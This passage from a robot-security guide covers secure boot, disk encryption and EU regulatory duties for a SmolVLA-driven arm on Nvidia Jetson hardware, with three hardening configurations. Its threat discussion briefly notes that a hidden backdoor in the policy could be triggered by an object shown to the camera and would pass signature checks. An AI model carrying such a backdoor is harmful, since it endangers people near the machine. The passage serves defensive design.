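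The quick-start method sends the fuse settings unencrypted, which Nvidia considers suitable only for development. For production, Nvidia recommends encrypting them. According to Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning*, the manufacturer first has to obtain a key from Nvidia. The extra preparation is worthwhile if another company assembles the robots, because its staff could otherwise copy the secrets.

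After installation, a standard Linux command shows whether secure boot is on. It reads the setting in UEFI, the later part of the boot chain, so it doesn't prove that the fuses are set correctly. The manufacturer still has to test a board with altered boot files.

#### Missing guidance for Thor

Nvidia now provides the instructions for secure boot on Thor that its earlier documentation lacked. In *Request for Secure Boot Documentation*, Tharun reported finding no detailed instructions while planning a product with Thor and JetPack 7. The security section of Nvidia's guide for Jetson Linux 38.2 listed disk encryption, the firmware TPM and rollback protection, but not secure boot. The guide for version 38.4 covers Thor's keys and fuses, and the guide for 39.2 adds the quick-start instructions.

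It is less clear when Nvidia fixed disk encryption on Thor. In the forum thread *Flash Thor with disk encryption (missing partition table file in BSP)*, a developer using version 38.2.1 ran the official command, which needed a layout file missing from the download. Another user confirmed this. The respondent called it a known issue, said that Thor's development kit supported neither disk encryption nor two copies of the root file system, and promised fixes in JetPack 7.1.

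JetPack 7.1 came out in January 2026, but the highlights and fixes in Nvidia's *Jetson Linux Release Notes r38.4* (2026) don't mention the missing file. Nvidia's *Partition Layout* now shows an encrypted layout for Thor and names the file, and Nvidia gives a command for installing it. The documentation is complete, but the older guide also named a file that wasn't there, so a manufacturer should check that the file is in the downloaded package, encrypt a test board and confirm that another computer can't read its drive.

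#### Costs that appear later

Nvidia says memory encryption adds little delay but gives no measurement. It also says the firmware TPM can delay real-time programs by several hundred microseconds when Linux uses it as a source of random numbers. A delay of 0.5 ms is 1.5% of the example arm's 33 ms control interval, but half the interval of an arm that expects a command every millisecond. Manufacturers can use OP-TEE's random-number generator instead, or confine the random-number task to a processor core that does no real-time work.

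Upgrades can also disrupt stored secrets. Besides the change in TPM keys, the default folder for OP-TEE's encrypted storage moved between versions 36.4.4 and 38.4. Nvidia tells manufacturers to account for the move. If they don't, trusted applications could start without their saved data.

The newest release is JetPack 7.2.2 with Jetson Linux 39.2.2, according to Nvidia. Version 39.2 added Orin boards to the JetPack 7 series, so the example arm could move to the same software as Thor. Version 36.5.2 also fixes the flaw that ONEKEY found, and should require fewer changes to an existing fleet.

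### What EU law and the standards require

Two EU regulations make some of these protections more than optional for companies that sell robots in Europe, but neither names secure boot, a TPM or any other specific technology.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and under its published text the duties begin in stages:

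| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining requirements for products and updates apply |

The manufacturer must submit a first report within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller one within 72 hours. This duty also covers products that were already on the market. A researcher's report alone, like the one on the G1 EDU, doesn't trigger these deadlines unless someone is exploiting the flaw.

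From December 2027, manufacturers may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Where automatic updates suit the product, they must be on by default, with a way to postpone them or opt out. A robot should postpone updates until it has finished its task.

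The Act also requires products to protect stored data, commands, programs and configuration against changes the user hasn't authorized. That wording covers the normalization statistics as well as the weights. The product has to report corruption too, so a loader that silently falls back to an older policy would probably not comply.

Manufacturers must also take care when they use third-party components, including open-source ones. A company that ships SmolVLA in its robot therefore can't leave the checking to Hugging Face, which published the model.

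#### The Machinery Regulation

Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Its section "Protection against corruption" requires manufacturers to identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must be able to show which safety-related software is installed, and it must record interventions in that software. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard.

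The control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Manufacturers must keep records of interventions and of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. On the example arm, these rules clearly cover the safety controller's firmware and limits. They may also cover SmolVLA, depending on the design. If the controller alone keeps people safe, the manufacturer can argue that safety doesn't depend on the policy, and updating the policy becomes much easier.

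The regulation requires that the control system of a machine whose behaviour evolves through machine learning keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a policy whose weights stay fixed after release. A controller that enforces joint limits would help meet the requirement either way.

A customer who installs a different policy could also acquire legal duties. They may count as the machine's manufacturer if the change creates a new hazard that the original manufacturer didn't foresee and the machine then needs new protective measures.

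#### IEC 62443 and ISO 10218

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. It defines four security levels by the threat each one protects against, which helps a manufacturer decide how much protection is enough. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 against skilled attackers with moderate resources, and level 4 against attackers with extensive resources.

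IEC 62443-4-2 sets requirements for components. It requires embedded devices to check their integrity during start-up even at security level 1. Level 2 adds proof that the boot software comes from the right source, signed updates and protection against physical tampering. At level 3, devices must also protect important keys in hardware. IEC 62443-4-1 covers the manufacturer's development process, including how it handles reports of flaws.

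The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires makers of industrial robots to consider security threats that could affect safety, but it doesn't replace a security standard. It also doesn't cover machines that serve the public, for which ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is a better starting point.

### Three configurations for the example arm

The following configurations are suggestions. Nobody has tested any of them as a complete system, and their start-up times are estimates for SmolVLA's 900 MB of weights.

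| | Laboratory arm | Commercial fleet | Unattended near the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 level to aim for | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Computer | Orin Nano, unfused | Orin Nano, fused | Industrial AGX Orin or IGX Thor, fused |
| Added parts | Switch for servo power | Safety microcontroller, lid switch | Two-processor safety controller, distance sensors, second camera, separate key chip, sealed enclosure |
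| Extra start-up time | 1.4 s | About 3 s, plus the remote check | About 3 s, plus the remote check |
| Running cost | Almost none | 1% of one processor core | Twice the inference work, 10% of one core, a sixteenth of the memory |

#### A laboratory arm

Researchers change their software every day, so this configuration should protect them against outsiders without interfering with their work. The arm goes on its own network, and its programs run without root access. The loader accepts only safetensors files and checks them against a signed manifest, which takes 1.4 seconds, as shown in the table. LeRobot's optional step limit catches many programming mistakes.

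The laboratory can turn on UEFI's signature checks from Ubuntu, since an administrator with the right key can turn them off again. It shouldn't burn any fuses, because a mistake could ruin the board and the added protection would be small. A visitor who could rewrite the board's boot software could disrupt the robot just as easily by unplugging the servo cable.

A Raspberry Pi would also be enough here if it only handled the cameras and servos while a desktop computer ran the policy. The connection between them would then need protection, such as an encrypted tunnel that authenticates both machines, because LeRobot provides none in versions up to 0.5.1.

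An attacker who gains root access still controls the arm completely, and so does anyone who can remove the drive. The power switch is the only protection against both, but using it can make the arm drop its load. A laboratory that builds an arm for its own use generally doesn't have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, because it doesn't sell the arm. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories.

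#### A commercial fleet

Suppose a company rents out 1,000 of these arms to warehouses. It can't watch each one, and one flaw would affect them all. Before the first delivery, it burns three signing keys into the fuses of each Orin Nano and enables key revocation and the firmware TPM. It signs the boot files, makes the root file system read-only and encrypts the drive.

The start-up delay comes from two hashes of about 1.4 seconds each, one of the files and then one of the weights as the GPU will read them. The arm then proves to the company's server which software it is running before the safety controller switches on the servos. A warehouse without a reliable internet connection needs a local server for these checks.

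While the arm works, the system uses 1% of one core to rescan the weights. Rescanning is too slow to prevent a bad movement but fast enough to stop the arm from running a damaged policy all day. The safety microcontroller limits what the arm can do until the damage is detected.

The parts should cost little compared with the arm. The main expense is staff to protect the signing keys, issue certificates, run the attestation server and release updates for at least five years. With certificates that last a week, the fleet needs about 143 renewals a day, so the company has to automate them. It should also keep a few test arms with the same fuses, because some problems with a signed update won't appear on an unfused development kit.

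An attacker who exploits a flaw in Linux can still command any movement within the safety controller's limits until someone restarts or repairs the arm. A backdoor in a release the company has signed passes every check. A magnetic pulse during inference can cause an undetected fault, and a warehouse employee with enough time can open the arm and bypass its controller.

#### A robot working unattended near the public

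An arm that serves coffee in a station at night has no operator nearby, and any passer-by could attack it. It needs everything in the fleet configuration and a computer with error-correcting memory. It computes each action chunk twice, which would take up 36% of the time between chunks on the Orin Nano. The company would have to measure this share again on the new board. Thor should have time to spare, since Maheshwari reports that the GR00T N1.5 policy ran 2.7 times as fast on it as on an AGX Orin.

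The larger computer also uses more electricity. Maheshwari gives a power draw of 40 to 130 W for the main Thor module. Running constantly at 130 W, it would use 3.1 kWh a day, which costs about €340 a year at €0.30 per kWh. IGX Thor, the industrial version with error correction, may draw a different amount.

The safety controller should control the policy computer's power as well as limit the arm's movements. Nvidia lists a known issue in which Thor sometimes hangs after many restarts in a row and recovers only after someone cuts the power. It also warns that a program can make a Jetson restart by requesting too much GPU memory. An attacker with an ordinary account might use this to force restarts, so the controller should stop trying to restart the computer after a few attempts, keep the arm in a safe position and alert a technician.

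The SO-101 is a poor choice for this job because its servos can't check who sent a command and the arm may fall when it loses power. The company should use an arm with brakes and independently certified safety functions. Buying that arm and certifying the whole installation would probably cost far more than the security parts.

These protections do not stop every attacker. Anyone who knows the trigger for a hidden backdoor can hold the object in front of the camera, whereas in a laboratory they would first have to get into the room. The policy still runs in ordinary memory, so an attacker with root access can rewrite it or make the arm spill coffee without exceeding any limit. A radio jammer can put the arm out of service by blocking its remote checks. Someone with good tools and several hours unobserved can break into the enclosure, and the company can rely only on the lid switch to reveal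 the break-in afterwards.
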